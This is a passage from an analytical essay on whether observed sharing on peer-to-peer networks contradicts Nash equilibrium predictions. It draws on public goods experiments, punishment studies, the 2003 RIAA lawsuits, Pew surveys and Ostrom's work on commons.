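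Wang and colleagues argued in *Reply to Strømland et al.* that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't show how much confusion there was in past ones.

Some of the confusion may come from the instructions. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an experiment by Ferraro and Vossler in which people gave less to computers when the instructions described contributions as donations instead of investments. In his 1995 experiment, Andreoni told students that they could earn a considerable amount by making "good investment decisions", and Houser and Kurzban followed his wording closely. Both experiments may therefore have confused people more than a plainer description would have.

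Andreoni reports that people in repeated games give more when each token they contribute returns more. Altruism predicts this because each token does more good, but so do theories of error such as quantal response equilibrium, because a mistaken gift loses less money. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no such effect in one-off games, contrary to both predictions. If the return matters only when people play repeatedly, they may be responding to what happened in earlier rounds. Only 2.8% of the participants in the one-off study said that they hadn't fully understood the task. Other players have failed comprehension tests far more often, so some people who misunderstand a game probably don't realise it.

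Confusion appears to explain a substantial part of the giving and probably much of the decline. It doesn't explain all of the giving, because people told that giving loses money still give more than a third of their tokens.

### Letting players punish

Fehr and Gächter tested what happens when contributors can punish free riders. Their 112 Zurich students played the four-person, 20-token game for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with a second stage, in which players saw what each member had given and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Cutting someone's earnings by 10% cost 1 token, by 30% cost 4 and by 100% cost 30. Selfish players would never pay to punish in the last round, so the threat would not be credible and the prediction was still that nobody would give anything.

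| | No punishment, average | No punishment, last round | Punishment, average | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers (new group each round) | 3.7 tokens | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners (same group throughout) | 7.5 tokens | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of Partners gave everything they had. The further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more heavily the others punished that player, and most of those punished gave more in the next round. A longer 1999 version of the paper attributes the punishment to anger at free riders.

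Punishing people also destroys money. Groups at first earned less with punishment than without it. Partners earned more with it from round four, and Strangers only in the last two rounds. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) reports that some later studies have found that the costs outweigh the gains, and argues that the result may depend on a combination of factors such as game length and group size.

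Punishment is an incentive, so it can't explain sharing on Gnutella, where users couldn't penalise free riders. It is more relevant to private BitTorrent communities, which can expel members. But the operators enforce the rules there, and ordinary members don't have to give anything up to punish someone.

### From the laboratory to file sharing

Most of what researchers know about cooperation comes from the laboratory. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, covers 135 papers, of which 120 are about laboratory games and 15 are about real-life situations.

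Players in laboratory games give to anonymous strangers at a loss, even when no software does it for them, which makes it more plausible that some Gnutella users did the same. Players also misunderstand short rules that an experimenter has just explained, so it is not surprising that many KaZaA users couldn't tell what they were sharing. Anonymity may not discourage giving. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* reports that Namibian villagers in a one-round game gave less when they knew who was in their group, although their contributions stayed secret either way.

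The downward spiral may not carry over to file sharing, because it depends on people seeing what others give. Laboratory players usually see the size of the pot after every round, but Gnutella users saw only search results, which could be plentiful even if most users shared nothing. A conditional cooperator who saw plentiful results might have assumed that most people were sharing, and kept sharing too.

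Short games also leave out the effect of newcomers. Players in Andreoni's 1995 experiment gave 56% of their tokens in the first round and 27% in the last, averaging 44% over the game. Suppose users of a network behaved like this, each leaving after ten rounds, with beginners constantly replacing them. A survey on any given day would then find average contributions of 44%, even though each user was giving less over time. Gnutella was growing fast enough to have a steady supply of beginners.

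A player who gave all 50 tokens in Andreoni's 1988 game lost 25 cents a round, probably more than a file sharer spent to send a song, but file sharers risked lawsuits. They also got nothing back from the files they shared, whereas a laboratory player gets back 40% or 50% of each contribution.

The limit on contributions is a greater obstacle to applying these results to file sharing. Players in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues gave an average of 6.7 tokens when they chose a single amount. Among 100 such players, the most generous one could supply at most 3% of the total, because each had only 20 tokens to give. On Gnutella in August 2000, the top 1% of computers offered 37% of the files. The public goods game may help explain why an ordinary user would share a few songs, but its players can't contribute on the scale of the people who shared thousands.

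## Does the observed sharing contradict the Nash prediction?

People shared files although the model predicted that nobody would. That observation could count against three things:

- *The theorem.* In a game with the payoffs that Golle and colleagues wrote down, every equilibrium leaves the library empty.
- *The payoff assumption.* Real users have those payoffs, so they care only about their own music, disk space and bandwidth.
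- *The equilibrium hypothesis.* People play a Nash equilibrium of whatever game they are in.

The theorem is a statement about a mathematical object, so no data can refute it. A surveyor who finds that the angles of a very large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees has learned that the Earth is curved, and Euclid's proof about flat triangles still stands. Similarly, Napster's full library shows that Napster wasn't the game in the model, or that its users didn't play that game as the model assumes.

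The payoff assumption is easier to refute. If someone knows what they give up by sharing, will never meet the other users again and still shares, they must care about something the model leaves out, because a selfish person would not share. Laboratory players come close to this case when they give away money in a game they play only once, though some of them misunderstand the rules.

Sharing alone doesn't count against the equilibrium hypothesis. If Ana gets a warm glow worth 2 from sharing a song, and sending it lowers her utility by 1, then sharing is her dominant strategy and she is playing her part in an equilibrium. To show that she isn't, we would need evidence other than the choice itself that she would have preferred to keep the song to herself.

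### Which game are people playing?

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that experimenters often say they have refuted an equilibrium prediction without finding out what their players wanted. One example is the ultimatum game. In a small version, Ana can offer Ben 50 or 10 dollars out of 100. Ben has to accept the 50 but can reject the 10, in which case neither gets anything. If both care only about money, Ben will accept 10 dollars, so Ana will offer 10.

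In real ultimatum games, many people offer a sizable share, and many reject small offers. These results can fit equilibrium theory, though researchers at first took them as evidence against it. The prediction rests on five claims: Ben prefers 10 dollars to nothing, he acts on his preferences, Ana knows both, she prefers 90 dollars to 50, and she acts on what she knows and wants. If Ben would rather get nothing than accept a small offer, and Ana knows it, equilibrium theory predicts that she will offer half.

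This small game has three possible outcomes. Weibull points out that each player could rank them in six ways, which makes 36 possible games with the same rules and the same money.

The sharing game between Ana and Ben has four outcomes, since both, neither or only one of them may share. Leaving out ties, each player can rank these in 24 ways, which makes 576 possible games. Ana's 24 rankings divide into four equal groups:

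- In six, she does better by not sharing, whatever Ben does. The selfish user of the model is one of these.
- In six, she does better by sharing, whatever Ben does, as a strong altruist would.
- In six, she wants to share only if Ben shares, like a conditional cooperator.
- In six, she wants to share only if Ben doesn't, perhaps because she cares that the network has something to offer.

If Ana and Ben are both conditional cooperators, there are two equilibria, one in which both share and one in which neither does. If only Ana shares, they are not in equilibrium, perhaps because she misjudged Ben. Players can know how much money each outcome pays without knowing what the others want, and Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, suggest that this may be one reason Nash equilibrium seems to predict poorly in experiments.

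### Why 34% fits every account

Every test of a theory also tests the assumptions that connect it to the data, so philosophers and economists speak of a joint test. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, calls these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses, and gives examples such as adequate payments, suitable participants and clear instructions. If the prediction fails, the theory or an auxiliary hypothesis may be wrong.

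In August 2000, about 34% of the Gnutella computers that Adar and Huberman logged were sharing files. This rejects the whole package of selfish users, costly sharing, a single round and faultless choice, but doesn't show which part is wrong. Each of these accounts reproduces the figure:

- *Altruism.* 34% of users get more satisfaction from sharing than it costs them, and the other 66% get less.
- *Error.* All users are selfish but choose with error, and their sensitivity to payoffs multiplied by the cost of sharing is 0.66.
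- *Reciprocity.* All users are selfish and choose perfectly, but they play a repeated game. If everyone downloads equally often, each sharer sends about 2.9 songs for every song received. With a 90% chance of another round, the sharers in Jian and MacKie-Mason's circles will do this if a song is worth more than about 3.3 times what it costs to send.

Only the last of these three accounts keeps both selfish payoffs and exact Nash equilibrium. The accounts differ more in what they predict when circumstances change.

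| What changes | Altruism | Reciprocity in a repeated game | Bounded rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing becomes more costly | Sharing falls as people reach the limits of their generosity | Sharing continues up to a threshold, then stops | Sharing falls if people weigh the cost badly, and doesn't change if they never think about it |
| The program stops sharing by default | Sharing recovers once people notice | Sharing recovers once people notice | Sharing falls and stays low |
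| The network grows | No change for warm glow; a rise or a fall if people care about others' benefit | Sharing falls, because people rarely meet the same partner again | No change |
| Other people share less | No change for warm glow; a rise if people want the files to be available | Sharing falls | No change |
| Users gain experience | No change | No change, or a rise as people find reliable partners | Sharing falls |

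These predictions assume that nothing else changes. If other people stop sharing and sharing then takes more work for those who remain, for example, the generous and the careless may both stop sharing too. Like selfish reciprocators, conditional cooperators share less when others share less, but they will also cooperate in a game played only once.

The rows about defaults and about other people's sharing best distinguish the accounts. The row about a higher cost distinguishes them least, because almost everybody should share less whichever account is right. Unfortunately, the largest change that researchers could study in the field was a change in cost.

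### The lawsuits of 2003

On 26 June 2003, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, announced that it would sue people who shared music. It filed the first 261 suits in September. PBS NewsHour's *Music Industry Files Hundreds of Lawsuits Against Internet Song Swappers* (2003) reports that the industry accused the defendants of distributing more than 1,000 files each on average. By the end of the year it had filed 382 suits, according to Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers*, and some defendants had reportedly settled for $2,500 to $10,000.

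Klumpp (2013), in *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement*, explains why a few lawsuits might be enough to stop sharing. Klumpp's game resembles Ana and Ben's, except that sending a song costs nothing, so selfish users have no reason to refuse and both sharing is an equilibrium. If sharers face even a tiny risk of being sued, free riding becomes weakly dominant and nobody shares in any equilibrium. Suing downloaders would work less well, because the expected penalty would have to exceed the value of the music.

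The lawsuits therefore tested whether users shared only because sharing had no downside for them, which would be consistent with the selfish model. If so, everyone who knew about the lawsuits should have stopped sharing.

The risk of being sued was small. Pew's figures imply that about 26 million Americans were sharing files of some kind in late 2003. If 7% of them offered more than 1,000 files, as on Gnutella in 2001, 382 lawsuits would have reached about one in 4,700 of those people. With a settlement of 10,000 dollars, the expected loss would have been about two dollars each. People who shared a few dozen songs faced almost no risk.

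The most detailed study followed users of Kazaa from March 2003 to March 2004. The entry *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)* in Copyright Evidence, a database of copyright research, gives the sample as 2,056 of the 6,000 most active users. The study recorded what these people shared without contacting them, so it gave them no reason to change their behavior. The researchers looked at four events: the June announcement, the September lawsuits, a court ruling on 19 December that made it harder for the RIAA to learn users' names, and a new round of lawsuits on 21 January against people it hadn't yet identified.

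Results quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* show that, over the four events, most of the substantial sharers reduced the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%. Most of the others also cut back, typically to a third of their original level. After the December ruling, which lowered the risk, the number of shared files tended to rise. Even so, plenty of music remained available.

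The study had no comparison group that the lawsuits couldn't affect. It also selected very active users, whose sharing was likely to fall later because some of them would have been sharing unusually heavily when they were chosen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that some people may have moved to other networks. The rise after the December ruling is harder to explain, because neither a return to normal nor a move to other networks would reverse when the legal risk dropped.

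If the lawsuits caused most of the fall, many large sharers knew they were sharing and could change how much they shared. They also don't seem to have been purely selfish. A 90% cut takes someone from 1,500 files to 150, well below the level the industry was suing over, but a selfish person would have no reason to keep sharing the remaining 150.

However, the lawsuits changed what people knew as well as what they risked. Klumpp informally polled game theory students at Indiana University in 2003 and 2004. Almost all had used file-sharing networks in the previous year, and at least a quarter had become free riders after hearing about the lawsuits. Another quarter hadn't known that free riding was possible and said they would now consider it. News of the lawsuits could therefore have reduced sharing even among people who weren't afraid of being sued, by showing them that they could free ride.

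### Surveys that seem to disagree

Telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project asked American internet users about their own behavior. Two analyses of these surveys came to different conclusions about sharing.

| Survey | Share files with others online | Download music |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2003 | 21% | 29% |
| June 2003 | 28% | not reported |
| November–December 2003 | about 20% | 14% |
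| January–February 2005 | 24% | 22% |

Pew reported that sharing fell from 28% in June 2003 to 20% at the end of the year. *Lesson Spurned?* (Bachmann, 2007) compared the end of the year with the spring instead and found almost no change, followed by a rise. The results differ because sharing apparently jumped by seven points between the spring and June, before the RIAA had sued any of these users, and then fell back. Each survey has a margin of error of about three points, so it is hard to know which earlier figure to trust.

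Downloading fell by half, although the RIAA was suing people for sharing. Klumpp's model instead predicts that people will stop sharing and keep downloading. Klumpp cites the surveys as showing that file sharing fell by about half, but that figure was for downloading. Pew suggested that some people may have become less willing to admit to either activity. The question about sharing also covered pictures and other lawful files, and anyone who didn't realize that their program was sharing would have answered no.

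Other evidence is similarly mixed. CNN (2003) reported a survey of 40,000 online panelists in which the number of shared music files fell 23%, from 852 million in April to 655 million in June. Almost all of that drop must have come before the announcement of 26 June. Earlier legal news or students going home for the summer may have contributed. NetFamilyNews, summarizing a CNET report, notes that the number of Kazaa users varied with the seasons. A source at a company that planted fake files on the networks told CNET that many more people were downloading without sharing.

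Geist (2006), in *6,000 Lawsuits Later and P2P Use Still on the Rise*, cites an estimate by the market research firm BigChampagne that use of peer-to-peer networks had grown 10% in a year. Klumpp also writes that Gnutella and FastTrack kept growing, although OECD analysts dated the start of FastTrack's decline to October 2003. Growth in users is weak evidence of sharing, because the new users may have been free riders.

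Together, the lawsuits are good evidence that users were not purely selfish people who shared only because it was free, but they do little to show whether people shared out of moderate generosity or by mistake.

### Ostrom's commons

Hardin thought that a commons would be ruined unless someone owned it or a government controlled it. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, reports that many local communities have managed forests, inshore fisheries and other shared resources successfully over long periods, while others have failed to prevent overuse. The conventional theory predicts that all of them would fail. Törbel, a Swiss village that Ostrom studied, has had written rules for its shared land since 1483.

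These cases count against Hardin's claim that only private ownership or outside control can work. Ostrom (2009) adds in *Beyond Markets and States* that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

The long-lived commons don't show that people cooperate without incentives. Their users decide who may use the resource and how much each may take. Users also monitor one another or appoint monitors who answer to them, and they penalize people who break the rules, lightly at first and more heavily for serious or repeated offenses.

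Such rules can make restraint a Nash equilibrium among selfish people. The four herdsmen described earlier do best as a group with five cows each, but any one of them gains 14 dollars by adding a sixth. If every offender is caught and fined, 15 dollars for each extra cow removes that temptation, because each cow after the sixth brings a smaller gain. If the monitor catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to be 30 dollars to deter them equally well.

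Somebody has to pay for the monitoring, which is a public good. Each of the other three herdsmen loses five dollars when a neighbor adds a sixth cow, so any one of them would gain by paying three dollars for a check that prevented it, but he would gain more if another herdsman paid. The communities Ostrom studied often solved this problem, but a model of selfish herdsmen can explain why their rules keep working more easily than it can explain why people set them up.

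Ostrom's laboratory experiments come closer to an incentive-free system. People who shared a resource took less of it, and earned more together, when they could talk to one another. Talking doesn't change what anyone earns from a given choice, so this result contradicts the prediction for selfish players. It may not extend to Napster, whose users could talk in chat rooms, because tens of millions of people can't easily make promises to one another.

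The closest parallel to Törbel in file sharing is a private BitTorrent community rather than Gnutella. Ostrom's long-lived commons also don't show how often such arrangements succeed, because researchers chose them for having lasted.

### Can the theory explain anything?

If economists may add whatever preferences they need after seeing what people do, no behavior can contradict Nash equilibrium. They can say that Ana enjoys sharing if she shares, and that she no longer enjoys it if she stops. Jian and MacKie-Mason make a related complaint that assuming altruism doesn't tell us how to encourage more sharing unless we know why people want to be altruistic. They also ask why people keep sharing in programs that share by default, since they could change the setting.

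Measuring preferences separately makes it possible to test whether players reach an equilibrium. Weibull proposes asking people to rank all the possible outcomes of a game before anyone plays it. The rankings determine the game and therefore its equilibria, and the players can then fail to reach one.

The contribution tables in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues show how this could work, although they record what people would do rather than how they rank outcomes. Most conditional cooperators wanted to give somewhat less than the others. Suppose all four members of a group want to give 80% of the others' average. If everyone gives 10 tokens, each would prefer to give 8, and if everyone gives 8, each would prefer 6.4, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. Contributions also fall towards zero if, as in the earlier example, one player always gives nothing and the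 other three match the average. About three-quarters of randomly formed groups would contain such a free rider.

On this reading, the measured preferences predict that most groups will give little or nothing, even though half of the players are willing to cooperate. But players who chose a single amount gave an average of 6.7 tokens. This counts against the equilibrium hypothesis without assuming that anyone is selfish. The players couldn't see one another's tables and may have expected too much of the others, in which case they acted sensibly on mistaken beliefs.

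Preferences are also hard to measure. Weibull notes that people may lie about them if they expect to play the game afterwards. A selfish Ana might claim to be a conditional cooperator to get Ben to share. People's preferences may also depend on the other players' preferences, so that Ana is generous only if Ben is. The same rules can then produce one game with two generous players and another with two selfish ones.

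Preferences can also depend on context. Weibull guesses that if the alternative were nothing, most people would accept 10 dollars while somebody else got 90, whereas many reject the same split when another player has deliberately chosen it over an equal one. A person's generosity in a laboratory therefore may not predict how many songs they would share with strangers.

Even so, the charge of unfalsifiability applies only to inferring the number of altruists from a count of sharers, which would fit any count. The theory can still be tested by predicting how those altruists will react to a new default setting.

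### Was the sharing a slow collapse?

A Nash equilibrium is a resting point, and its definition doesn't specify how long people take to reach it. Weibull describes two interpretations that John Nash gave. In one, rational players who know the game play it once. In the other, which Nash called the mass-action interpretation, large populations play repeatedly and learn from what they observe. Under the second interpretation, a network could be full of files because its users were still learning not to share.

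Suppose all users start out sharing by default, and 5% of sharers stop each month. In a network with no newcomers, 54% of users still share after a year and under 5% after five years. If the network instead triples in size every year, as Gnutella did in the year to June 2005, newcomers keep the sharing rate at about 66%, even though every user eventually stops sharing. If the growth stops, the rate falls to 19% within two years.

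The counts from Gnutella's years of growth can't rule out a slow collapse. The increase in seeding on public BitTorrent sites is evidence against one, though faster connections may have hidden a decline in users' willingness to share.

The idea also needs an explanation for the delay. Laboratory players cut their contributions substantially within ten rounds, and a user who wants to stop sharing usually needs to change only one setting. Learning could take years if people never see what they lose by sharing, but then they have little reason to learn at all. A prediction of collapse that gives no date also cannot be proven wrong.

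If 5% of the remaining sharers stopped each month, the library would still not be empty ten years after growth stopped. If everyone had been sharing at the start, about 0.2% would still be doing so, or 2,100 people in a network of a million. To supply one song per user per day, each would have to send about 470 songs a day, which would take 33 hours at 128 kilobits a second. Downloads would become unbearably slow long before the last file disappeared.

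Napster closed too soon to test any of this. It ran for 26 months. At the same rate of learning, 26% of its first users would still have been sharing when it shut down, even if nobody new had joined.
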